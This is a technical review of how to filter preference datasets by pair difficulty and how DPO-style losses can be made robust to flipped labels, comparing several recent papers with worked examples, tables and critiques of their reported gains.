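Many developers start from a public dataset in which every pair already has a label. They can no longer choose what people judge, but they can choose which judgments to train on. The usual procedure is short:

1. Compute a score for every labelled pair.
2. Rank the pairs by that score.
3. Keep a fixed share from one end of the ranking, such as the top half or the bottom tenth.
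4. Train the reward model or the policy on that share and ignore the rest.

Filtering is useful if the smaller set trains a better model, or an equally good one with less compute. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the easier or the harder pairs. Some report gains from dropping the hardest pairs, others report gains from keeping almost only those, and they don't all measure difficulty in the same way.

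### Four scores

The cheapest score uses ratings that come with the dataset. In UltraFeedback, a language model rated the responses, and the higher-rated one in each pair became the preferred response. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, score each pair by the difference

M = s⁺ − s⁻,

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the ratings of the preferred and the rejected response. They call a pair difficult if M is small. Because the ratings decided the label, M is never negative, so it can't reveal a flipped label.

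Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select labelled pairs by the DPO reward gap g, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. They compute g with a selector, a model that has already been through preference training, and use the same model before that training as the reference. If g is slightly above zero, the selector's implicit reward is only slightly higher for the response labelled as better, and if g is negative, it is higher for the other response. The developer can then train a different model on the selected pairs.

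Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure difficulty by validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair that the scoring model hasn't seen:

V = average of −log σ(g) over the held-out models.

They split the dataset in half at random, train one model on each half with DPO, and compute each pair's loss using the model trained on the other half. They do this three times, training six models in total, and average each pair's three losses to get V, which is high for hard pairs.

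Validation loss is a faster substitute for measuring the training step after which a model's gap on a pair stays above 0.4. Gao and colleagues tracked that step for 300 test pairs over 40 runs, using four models and ten samples of training data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so difficulty measured this way does not just reflect one training run. The correlation between validation loss and that training step was about 0.93.

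The last score applies to a prompt rather than a pair. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have the policy write several responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model r. The predicted chance that response i beats response j is p_ij = σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)), and the preference variance is

PVar = average of (p_ij − ½)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

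The variance is 0 if the reward model scores every response equally, and it can't exceed 0.25. Three responses with scores of 0, 0 and 2 give a variance of about 0.10.

### Five pairs, ranked twice

The validation loss V = log(1 + e^(−g)) falls as the reward gap g rises, so when the same model computes both, they contain the same information, and the comparisons with the smallest gaps have the highest losses. Gao and colleagues keep the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest loss, while Qi and colleagues keep the tenth of comparisons with the smallest gaps. If the same model scored the comparisons, these rules would select from opposite ends of one ranking.

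Ratings can order the pairs quite differently. In the invented example below, one model computes both the gap and the loss.

| Invented pair | Rating difference | DPO reward gap | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and wrong answers to a long sum | 3.0 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| B: a plain answer and a rambling one full of emojis | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| C: two almost identical summaries | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
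| D: a simple question with a flipped label | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| E: two good recipes, one in a style the model has learned to favour | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.26 |

The rating difference orders the pairs from easiest to hardest as A, B, D, C, E, and the reward gap orders them as B, E, C, A, D. A developer who can keep only two pairs would select A and B by largest rating difference, B and E by lowest loss, and D and A by smallest reward gap.

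Pair A is rated easiest because any competent judge can see which sum is right, but a small language model can't do the arithmetic. None of the three rules keeps pair C, although its gap is closest to zero. The rule for small gaps ranks by signed value, so it selects pairs with negative gaps before near ties.

### Dropping pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao and colleagues argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them harms it. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

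| Starting model | Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Easiest half | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

These are large gains for a method that only removes data. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit comes mainly from leaving out the hard ones. However, Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut after seeing how models scored on the same 805 prompts, although with a different judge. They also didn't compare against a model trained on a random half of the data, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from training on less data.

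They tested other explanations for the harm on Mistral-7B with Argilla-7k, a smaller, higher-quality dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the decline, and neither did mixing random pairs into the later, harder batches. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help either, so they conclude that wrong labels aren't the main cause. That test is weaker than it sounds, because if a third of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that third but make the rest wrong.

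In the paper's own examples from around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels are right but the tasks need skills that a 7-billion-parameter model may lack, such as adding a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the very hardest pairs, some labels are plainly wrong. For example, one prompt asks only for punctuation, but the preferred response adds a long description of a coastal ferry route.

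Experiments that vary model size give better support for the capacity argument. With Qwen 2.5 models on Argilla-7k, the best share of data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. Each figure is the peak of a parabola fitted to ten runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the share rises with model size, as the argument predicts. A filter tuned for a small model would therefore probably discard too much data for a large one.

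The gains were less dependable when Pang and colleagues trained their own version from the published validation losses, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. On an instruction-tuned version of the model, Selective DPO's length-controlled rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, which may explain much of the raw gain.

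### Keeping the smallest gaps

A DPO update shrinks as the gap grows, so a pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin changes it little. Qi and colleagues therefore computed gaps with a model based on Llama 3, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on them. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better response.

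| Dataset | Pairs | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 385,000 | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected tenth beats a random tenth everywhere, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but it beats the full dataset only on SHP. Qi and colleagues report 20 comparisons with the full set, covering four categories of test and a total for each dataset. The selected tenth is ahead in 11 of them, or 55%, which doesn't support their claim that it surpasses full-data training in over 67.5% of cases.

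They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with DPO and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The selected tenth beat the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons. But a random tenth also beat the full dataset in four of the eight, so choosing hard pairs explains only part of the advantage. Perhaps the settings suited a short training run better than a long one. Selection added between 0.9 and 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate over the random tenth.

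Another problem with the argument from update size is that it assumes the gap g is never negative, meaning that the selector never disagrees with the label. But the ranking puts the pairs with the most negative gaps first. If the selector disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, which is likely in a noisy dataset, every pair in the selected tenth has a negative gap. Flipped labels should be concentrated there, and they produce the largest updates.

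The method's success is therefore surprising. On HH-RLHF, where many labels look wrong, a reward model trained on the tenth of pairs with the smallest reward gaps still scored 70.5%, against 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full set. This may be because the reward gap is a poor indicator of whether a label is correct. The gap adds up over every token, so long responses can shift it substantially in either direction, and many pairs with negative gaps may be correctly labelled. Qi and colleagues don't report how many of the selected gaps were negative or how many of those labels were wrong.

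Length explains some of the benefit. The selected responses were longer than average, and keeping the longest tenth of Skywork gave 73.0%, which closes a little over a quarter of the gap between the random tenth and the selected tenth.

Keeping only the very smallest gaps may hurt accuracy. On SHP, accuracy was 62.8% with the smallest 5% of gaps, down from 70.6% with the smallest 10%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and the selected 10% of UltraFeedback did much better with only 6,100. A high concentration of wrong labels among the pairs with the smallest gaps could explain it.

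### Training close pairs by imitation

Pang and colleagues accept that DPO works poorly on close pairs but doubt that developers should throw them away. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels of rating difference and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B separately on 5,000 pairs from each level. The win rates fell as the rating difference shrank.

They attribute this to likelihood displacement. DPO rewards a larger gap between two responses, whatever happens to the probability of each. When the responses share most of their wording, an update that lowers the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one, even as the gap widens.

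Their method, MixDPO, uses ordinary DPO on the pairs with larger rating differences, sorted from easy to hard. For the 7,387 pairs with a difference below 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Imitation can't lower the probability of the preferred response. Flipped labels on near ties also do little harm, because the model then copies a response that is almost as good.

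On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% and the raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. On Mistral-7B, it raised the length-controlled rate from 5.1% to 7.7%. But on Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 16.6% with MixDPO, lower than the 20.4% it scored with plain DPO.

The result is also sensitive to the cutoff. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, which is below plain DPO. At 1.5, the raw win rate was 2.6%, lower than before any preference training. In another test, the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth to simulate rating errors. The length-controlled win rate dropped to 8.7%, so most of the gain depends on choosing the right pairs for imitation. The language model that rates the pairs must therefore be unusually precise.

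### Whether "hard" means the same thing

A small rating difference means that an outside judge considers two responses about equally good. A high validation loss means that models of the same kind, trained on the other half of the dataset, fail to predict the label. This can happen because the pair is a near tie, the task is too hard for the model, or the label is wrong. A small reward gap can have the same causes, but Qi and colleagues measured it with a selector trained on other data, so differences in taste between the two sets of annotators are another possible cause.

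Validation loss and rating difference don't match closely in practice. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three levels of validation loss and found that the rating differences at each level largely overlapped. Pang and colleagues report a positive correlation between the two measures, meaning that pairs with larger rating differences tend to have higher losses. If both measured difficulty, those pairs should have lower losses, so either the correlation is misdescribed or the measures conflict. The decline that Pang and colleagues found for small rating differences therefore doesn't confirm the claim by Gao and colleagues about high losses.

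The conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is more direct, because both teams tested their rules on UltraFeedback. Several differences could still explain it. One team kept half the data and the other a tenth, they trained different models, and only one scored pairs with models trained on the same dataset. Qi and colleagues included a baseline called Selective DPO and beat it, but they describe it as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty. Gao and colleagues describe their own method differently.

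A fair test would score the pairs with one model, then train another separately on equal-sized samples from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking and on a random sample. None of the three papers does this for the reward gap. Until someone does, neither rule is a safe default, and a developer who filters by difficulty should at least compare the result with that of training on a random subset of the same size.

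### Looking for bad labels directly

An earlier paper, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), tried to separate wrong labels from hard ones by comparing the human labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight models contradicted the label in 7% of pairs, and between one and three agreed with it in another 19%.

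Reward models can be wrong too, so the researchers drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and asked three people to judge them and explain their reasoning. Unlike the original annotators, these people could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. In one pair whose label all eight models disagreed with, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labelled as better suggests asking the dog, while the other suggests a bed and some toys.

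Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the notes. The table shows how often each source explained three kinds of problematic pair: pairs on which both the eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, pairs with two bad responses, and pairs that split the annotators.

| Source | Label rejected | Both responses bad | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|
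| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| A question of taste, such as where to travel | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria, such as a direct answer against a follow-up question | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Most of these sources are not annotator mistakes. For example, even a careful annotator can't give a meaningful label when choosing between two ways of cheating in an exam. Only the first source calls for a correction, and in this sample it was concentrated in comparisons where all the reward models disagreed with the label.

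Source-Aware Cleaning turns that pattern into three rules. It reverses the label when all eight reward models score the other response higher. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, it deletes pairs where only one to three models agree with the label, because these often contain two bad responses. It keeps everything else, including pairs that depend on taste. The method needs no new human labels, though the reward models were trained on other preference datasets.

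Yeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original data and on the cleaned data. GPT-4o rated the answers of the model trained on cleaned data as better than or equal to the other model's on 77% of 100 test prompts, the highest figure among the cleaning methods they tried. With three other training algorithms, the figure was between 71% and 73%. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they appear to have cleaned the test set for the second figure with the same reward models. Part of the improvement would then come from removing difficult comparisons from the test set.

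Later evidence on reversing labels is less encouraging. When Gao and colleagues used one of the strongest reward models to correct labels in UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.9 on Llama-3-8B. HH-RLHF may have more errors to correct than UltraFeedback. Newer methods often give suspect labels less weight in training instead of choosing between keeping and reversing them.

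### Filtering prompts by preference variance

Preference variance does not use the labels. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. A model gives nearly the same answer every time it is asked whether it is an AI assistant, so there is little to learn from comparing any two of its responses. If it is asked how to hack a computer, it might refuse or comply, and people will strongly prefer one to the other.

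They prove that the average DPO update for a prompt has a size of at most

C · PVar^(1/3),

where C depends on β, the length of the responses and how sensitive the model is to its parameters. If most predicted preferences are close to one half, the updates from the two orders of a pair nearly cancel. Cutting the variance to an eighth halves the limit. This is only an upper bound, so it shows that low-variance prompts can't produce large updates, but not that high-variance prompts will produce useful ones. The proof also concerns the variance under the model in training. A developer estimates it once, beforehand, with an outside reward model, and the bound loosens as the policy moves away from its starting point.

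In the main experiment, the policy generated new responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the training pair. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on half the prompts.

| Starting model | Prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
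| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The high-variance half always performs best, though its lead over a random half ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points. Because the same reward model measured the variance and chose the pairs, this half also contained pairs with larger differences in predicted reward. The method therefore favours pairs with a clear winner to some extent, as rating filters do.

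Selecting prompts by preference variance worked better than the more obvious rule of keeping those with the largest difference between any two responses. The margin was 0.4 to 2.1 points on prompts from HH-RLHF and from WebGPT, a set of factual questions, with reward models of three sizes. A single odd response can produce the largest difference, while the variance depends on all the responses. Guo and colleagues say that the advantage widens with the smallest reward model, but in their results it is widest with the middle-sized one.

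They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on existing UltraFeedback labels for the 10% of prompts with the highest variance. The length-controlled win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% when they used all the prompts. They did not train on a random 10% of prompts for comparison, and the experiment by Qi and colleagues shows why that matters. Guo and colleagues say the labels came from humans, whereas Qi and colleagues and Pang and colleagues say they came from language models.

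Preference variance doesn't require a label, so a developer can compute it before anyone judges a pair and use it for active selection. This saves human time, which filtering by validation loss or signed reward gap can't do. However, preference variance can't detect a flipped label.

### What filtering throws away

A filter that ranks all pairs together can remove most examples of a rare skill. After training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower score to the filter dropping many mathematical pairs, which tend to be hard, and to the model often giving the right answer in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

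Keeping only the hard pairs didn't preserve reasoning accuracy either. Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps gave worse results on RewardBench's reasoning questions than training on the full dataset, for all four datasets, and worse results than training on a random tenth for three of them. On Skywork, accuracy on those questions was 83.5% with all the data and 61.4% with the smallest-gap tenth. A general difficulty score doesn't measure whether a pair teaches something the finished model needs. Methods that estimate each pair's effect on a target set address this directly.

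Filters can also distort the labels that remain. Suppose 100 pairs all have a true margin of 1, so that 73 labels favour the better response and 27 favour the other, none of them by mistake. A reward model trained on all of them can recover a margin of log(73/27), or about 1. If a filter removes 20 of the 27 because they look like errors, the estimate rises to log(73/7), or about 2.3. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but its estimated margin is far too large. During policy training with β = 0.5, the extra 1.3 would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 14. Any filter that removes labels for disagreeing with a model carries this risk, and reversing those labels instead of removing them increases it.

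Dropping pairs with small rating differences causes a different problem. Near ties help a reward model learn when two responses deserve similar scores. Without them, it learns only from clear winners and may exaggerate small differences in style. Some close ratings also reflect real disagreement between people, and filtering them out as noise will bias the data toward the majority's preferences.

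Finally, filtering wastes the human judgments it discards. Keeping a tenth of SHP leaves about 346,000 judgments unused. On Skywork, Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to score the pairs and train on the selected tenth, compared with 126 minutes to train on everything, so the filter saved 43 minutes of computing.

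## Training that allows for wrong labels

A developer can keep most or all suspect comparisons and change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. The simplest corrections assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Newer ones use the policy's DPO reward gap to estimate how reliable each label is.

### One flip rate for every label

Let d be the DPO reward gap measured in the direction of the label, so that a positive d means the policy agrees with the label. Ordinary DPO minimises ℓ(d) = −log σ(d). With the opposite label, the same comparison would have the loss ℓ(−d), and both standard corrections use that second loss:

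- Conservative DPO: (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d)
- Robust DPO: [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trace conservative DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. The method assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong. With ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses is log 4, about 1.4. Training stops widening the gap there, so the policy doesn't become overconfident about any single label.

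Robust DPO is their own proposal. Subtracting the opposite loss looks like a mistake, because it makes training push harder on every label, including the flipped ones. The justification is what happens on average. If the correct label would give a gap of d, a flipped one gives −d, and the expected robust loss is

(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε) + ε · [(1 − ε)ℓ(−d) − εℓ(d)] / (1 − 2ε).

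The two ℓ(−d) terms cancel. The ℓ(d) terms add up to ℓ(d) · [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals ℓ(d) because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The robust loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many noisy labels it averages to the loss that clean labels would have given. The table shows this for a gap of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
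| Ordinary DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 |
| Robust DPO | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 |

The negative loss is harmless, because training depends only on how the loss changes with d. Whatever the gap, robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), here one third, to the strength of each label's push. A correct label pushes the gap up with strength 0.45 instead of 0.12, and a flipped label pushes it down with strength 1.21 instead of 0.88. Four correct labels and one flipped label therefore give the same average push as five correct labels under ordinary DPO.

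Robust DPO's correction for wrong labels adds variance to the loss. A single robust loss is either −0.54 or 2.79, and its standard deviation of 1.33 is ten times its mean, which is why robust DPO still needs more labels than DPO would need on clean data. Ordinary DPO's force on a comparison fades as the gap widens, whereas robust DPO's never falls below one third. A network that can memorise individual labels could therefore widen the gap on a flipped comparison without limit. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues exclude this in their proofs by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded.

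Conservative DPO worsens the bias from flipped labels. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the loss treats each label as 20% likely to be wrong, the average update equals that of ordinary DPO with 32% of labels flipped (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). The next table gives the gap each loss would converge to with unlimited labels, for a pair with a true margin of 1 and a real flip rate of 0.2.

| Loss | Estimated margin |
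|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.57 |
| Conservative DPO, ε set to 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Robust DPO, ε set to 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Robust DPO, ε set to 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Robust DPO, ε set to 0.3 | 1.71 |

Every row ranks the two responses correctly, so random flips mainly distort the size of the margin. Robust DPO recovers that size only if the developer knows ε. If the developer guesses too low, the margin stays partly shrunk. Guessing too high is riskier. With ε set to 0.3, the loss has no minimum for pairs on which more than 83% of people agree, so the margin grows until something else stops it.

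An older correction avoids this extra force. It minimises the negative logarithm of the recorded label's probability, (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d). This also settles on a margin of 1 when ε is right, but at a gap of −2 it pushes against the policy's preference with a force of only 0.23. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) credit the method to a 1988 paper by the statistician J. B. Copas. In their simulations with randomly flipped labels, the method's average error was 0.385 of the true parameter's length, compared with 0.406 for robust DPO and 0.632 for ordinary DPO.

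Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled 10,000 comparisons, and the researchers then flipped each label with probability 0.4. The same classifier scored the trained models' outputs. DPO trained on clean labels scored 0.99, near the top of the scale. With the flipped labels, robust DPO also scored 0.99, ordinary DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The researchers also used each loss to train a reward model, and then trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning. In that setup the robust loss scored 0.94, the conservative loss 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78, so the conservative loss did improve on the ordinary one.

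That experiment suits the method, because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. On HH-RLHF they had to choose a rate and used 0.1. Robust DPO again did better, but by less than in the experiment with random flips. It improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model's by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

### Discarding, damping and absorbing suspected flips

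A single flip rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Newer methods look for these by checking where the policy disagrees with the label. If d is strongly negative, the policy has learned from the other comparisons to favour the response that this label marks as worse, so the label may be wrong.

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) discard suspected flips during training. They give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and fix the sum of the weights, for example at 80% of the dataset's size. They prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1, with the 1s going to the comparisons with the lowest loss. The method alternates between training the policy and choosing the comparisons again, so a comparison dropped in one round can return in the next.

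This depends on flipped labels having higher losses than correct ones, but Liang and colleagues show that the DPO loss separates them poorly before training has converged. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and people prefer the better response 60% of the time. A correct label is then guaranteed a lower loss than a flipped one only if the policy's predicted preferences are within 4 percentage points of their final values. ROPO therefore also damps the updates from labels the policy strongly disagrees with. In ordinary DPO, a label's weight in the update rises towards 1 as the policy's disagreement grows. In ROPO, the weight peaks at mild disagreement and then falls. With the damping parameter at 5, it peaks at 1 and falls to 0.56. Liang and colleagues report that the win rate dropped by at most 4% when they flipped 40% of the labels.

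Because its budget is fixed, ROPO discards the same share of a clean dataset as of a noisy one. To make up for the loss, it samples new responses to some of the discarded prompts.

Hölder-DPO doesn't need a separate discarding step. Luo and colleagues describe its loss as redescending, which means that a label's influence on training falls back towards zero once the model disagrees with it strongly enough. The comparisons left with almost no influence are the suspected errors. Neither ROPO nor Hölder-DPO treats a suspected flipped label as evidence that the other response is better.

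R3M instead adds a separate number s to each comparison's gap d, so that the loss becomes ℓ(d + s), and adds a penalty of λ|s|. For most labels s stays at zero. When the policy's gap strongly contradicts a label, a large s lowers the loss by more than it adds in penalty, so the label changes the policy less. But the penalty only caps the size of the loss's gradient with respect to d at λ. A flipped label still pushes the policy the wrong way with a gradient of that size, however strong the evidence against it, and Luo and colleagues criticise this bias.

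### PLC-DPO

A flipped label still shows which response the annotator preferred, if training can recognise it and turn it round. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, propose a loss that can do this. For every comparison, it divides a total weight of 1 among three states:

- clean, with the ordinary loss ℓ(d), which pushes the gap in the label's direction;
- flipped, with the loss ℓ(−d), which pushes it in the opposite direction;
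- tied, with the loss log(1 + e^|d|), which pulls the gap towards zero.

To compute the weights, PLC-DPO first standardizes the gap d by subtracting a running average of recent gaps and dividing by their running standard deviation. With the default settings, it then scores the clean state by the result z as z/0.55, the flipped state as −z/0.55 and the tied state as −|z|/1.15, and adds a starting preference for each state. A softmax over these scores gives the weights.

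If the three states start out equal, a comparison at z = −1.5 gets a weight of 98% on "flipped". Two safeguards limit the effect of these weights. The first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO, because early gaps carry little information. After that, the loss mixes ordinary DPO with the three-state loss, using more of the three-state loss when one state clearly dominates. At z = −1.5, the reversed label gets 81% of the total weight, so the comparison now trains the model toward the opposite of its original label. At z = 0, no state dominates and the loss is ordinary DPO.

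Subtracting the average gap can put most of the loss on the reversed label even when the policy agrees with the original one. Suppose the average gap is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a comparison has a gap of 0.2. The policy agrees with the label, but z is −0.8, and with equal starting weights about 60% of the loss goes to the reversed label. A starting preference for "clean" makes such reversals rarer, but the method still measures agreement relative to other comparisons.

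The tied state has only a small effect on how the method handles ties. With equal starting weights, it can never have the highest score, since one of the other two scores is above zero whenever z isn't zero. When Cho and colleagues applied a trained policy to the MultiPref dataset, the average weight on "tied" rose only from 0.081 where the annotators agreed unanimously to 0.100 where most of them had chosen a tie. Near ties get weaker updates mainly because the clean and flipped losses cancel.

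### RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the recorded label as

wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d).

This is Copas's formula with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each comparison. At w = 1, the comparison is used as in ordinary DPO. At w = ½, the probability is one half whatever the policy does, so the comparison has no effect. Below ½, the comparison pushes the policy in the opposite direction, and at w = 0 the label is fully reversed.

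With one free weight per label, the model could fit any dataset by treating the labels that disagree with it as unreliable. Training could even reverse every label and produce the opposite policy, which would fit just as well. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty on −log w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and at first rises steeply enough that a mild disagreement doesn't justify changing a label's weight. It then flattens, so the penalty for fully reversing a label is finite.

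Training alternates between two steps, starting from a policy trained with ordinary DPO:

1. Hold the policy fixed and update the weights. Divide each gap by a robust estimate of the spread of all gaps to get z, without subtracting the average. A negative z therefore always means that the policy disagrees with the label.
2. Hold the weights fixed and train the policy on the formula above, using the original gaps.

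On the first pass, a comparison keeps w = 1 unless z is below −c, where c is a cut that the developer chooses. Below the cut, the published update simplifies to

w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|)).

At c = 0.85 and z = −1.5, this gives 0.573/0.777, or about 0.74. The correction affects training more than its size suggests. If the original gap is also −1.5, the strength of the label's effect on training drops from 0.82 to 0.20.

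Later passes start from the reduced weight, where the penalty is less steep, so the weight can fall further. A second constant sets how soon the penalty flattens, which determines whether the weight can reach zero. In the settings Luo and colleagues used for language models, no weight can fall below 0.54. A strongly contradicted comparison then keeps less than a tenth of its usual influence on training, and RW-DPO never reverses a label. With these settings, RW-DPO works much like a gradual version of ROPO without a fixed budget.

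| Method | What happens to a suspected flip |
|---|---|
| Conservative and robust DPO | The same correction as for every other label |
| ROPO | Damped, then discarded |
| Hölder-DPO | Force falls towards zero |
| R3M | A separate term absorbs the disagreement, but some force remains |
| PLC-DPO | Mostly reversed, if the evidence is strong |
| RW-DPO | Weakened, or reversed if the settings allow it |

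### How much one label can reveal

Disagreement between the policy and a label doesn't prove that the label was flipped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some annotators are expected to sincerely prefer the response that most others reject, and such a choice can't be distinguished from a recording error by looking at a single label.

Luo and colleagues work out the resulting limit on detecting flipped labels. Suppose a method knows the true margin m exactly and each label has a 50% chance of having been flipped. Its best strategy is to call a label flipped whenever the label contradicts the margin, and it will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), or 12% at a margin of 2.

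Flips are rarer than correct labels, so a contradicting label is weaker evidence of a flip. With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 2, a flip produces a contradicting label with probability 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176, and an honest minority choice does so with probability 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. Only 0.176/0.271, or 65%, of the contradicting labels are flips. A method that reversed all of them would introduce an error in about one of every three reversals.

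| True margin | Error when flips are as likely as not | Share of contradicting labels that are flips, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 23% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

Flipped labels on near ties are almost impossible to identify. If 20% of labels are flipped and the margin is 0.2, knowing that a label contradicts the margin raises the probability that it was flipped only to 23%. At this flip rate, a contradicting label is more likely to be a flip than an honest choice only when the margin is above log 4, or about 1.4. At a flip rate of 10%, the threshold is about 2.2.

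Finding every flip in a large dataset requires much larger margins. Luo and colleagues prove that the smallest margin must grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, every pair would need a margin of about 10, which no preference dataset has. At that margin, people would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 tries. A better loss function can't relax this limit, but it can be relaxed with more evidence about a comparison, such as who labelled it.

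In simulations, the researchers first flipped only labels with a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, and 91% of its flags were right. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the correct ones, so only 35% of its flags were right. When the researchers lowered the minimum margin to 1.5, RW-DPO flagged only 70% of the flipped labels. They tuned the methods with clean labels for a fifth of each simulated dataset, and a developer would have to pay for such labels.

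With random flips and symmetrical features, even a good correction barely changes which response gets the higher reward. RW-DPO cut the overall error from 0.632 to 0.381, but the angle between the estimated and the true reward direction only fell from 0.383 to 0.378 radians. As in the calculation for a margin of 1, the flips had shrunk the rewards without changing the ranking much. The ranking suffers when flips depend on the content of the responses, for instance because annotators are repeatedly misled by confident wording. Such flips also distort the first round of ordinary DPO, and Luo and colleagues note that RW-DPO can then stay close to the wrong estimate it started from. When they flipped 40% of all labels in skewed data and let an irrelevant feature influence which labels were flipped, no method recovered the right direction.

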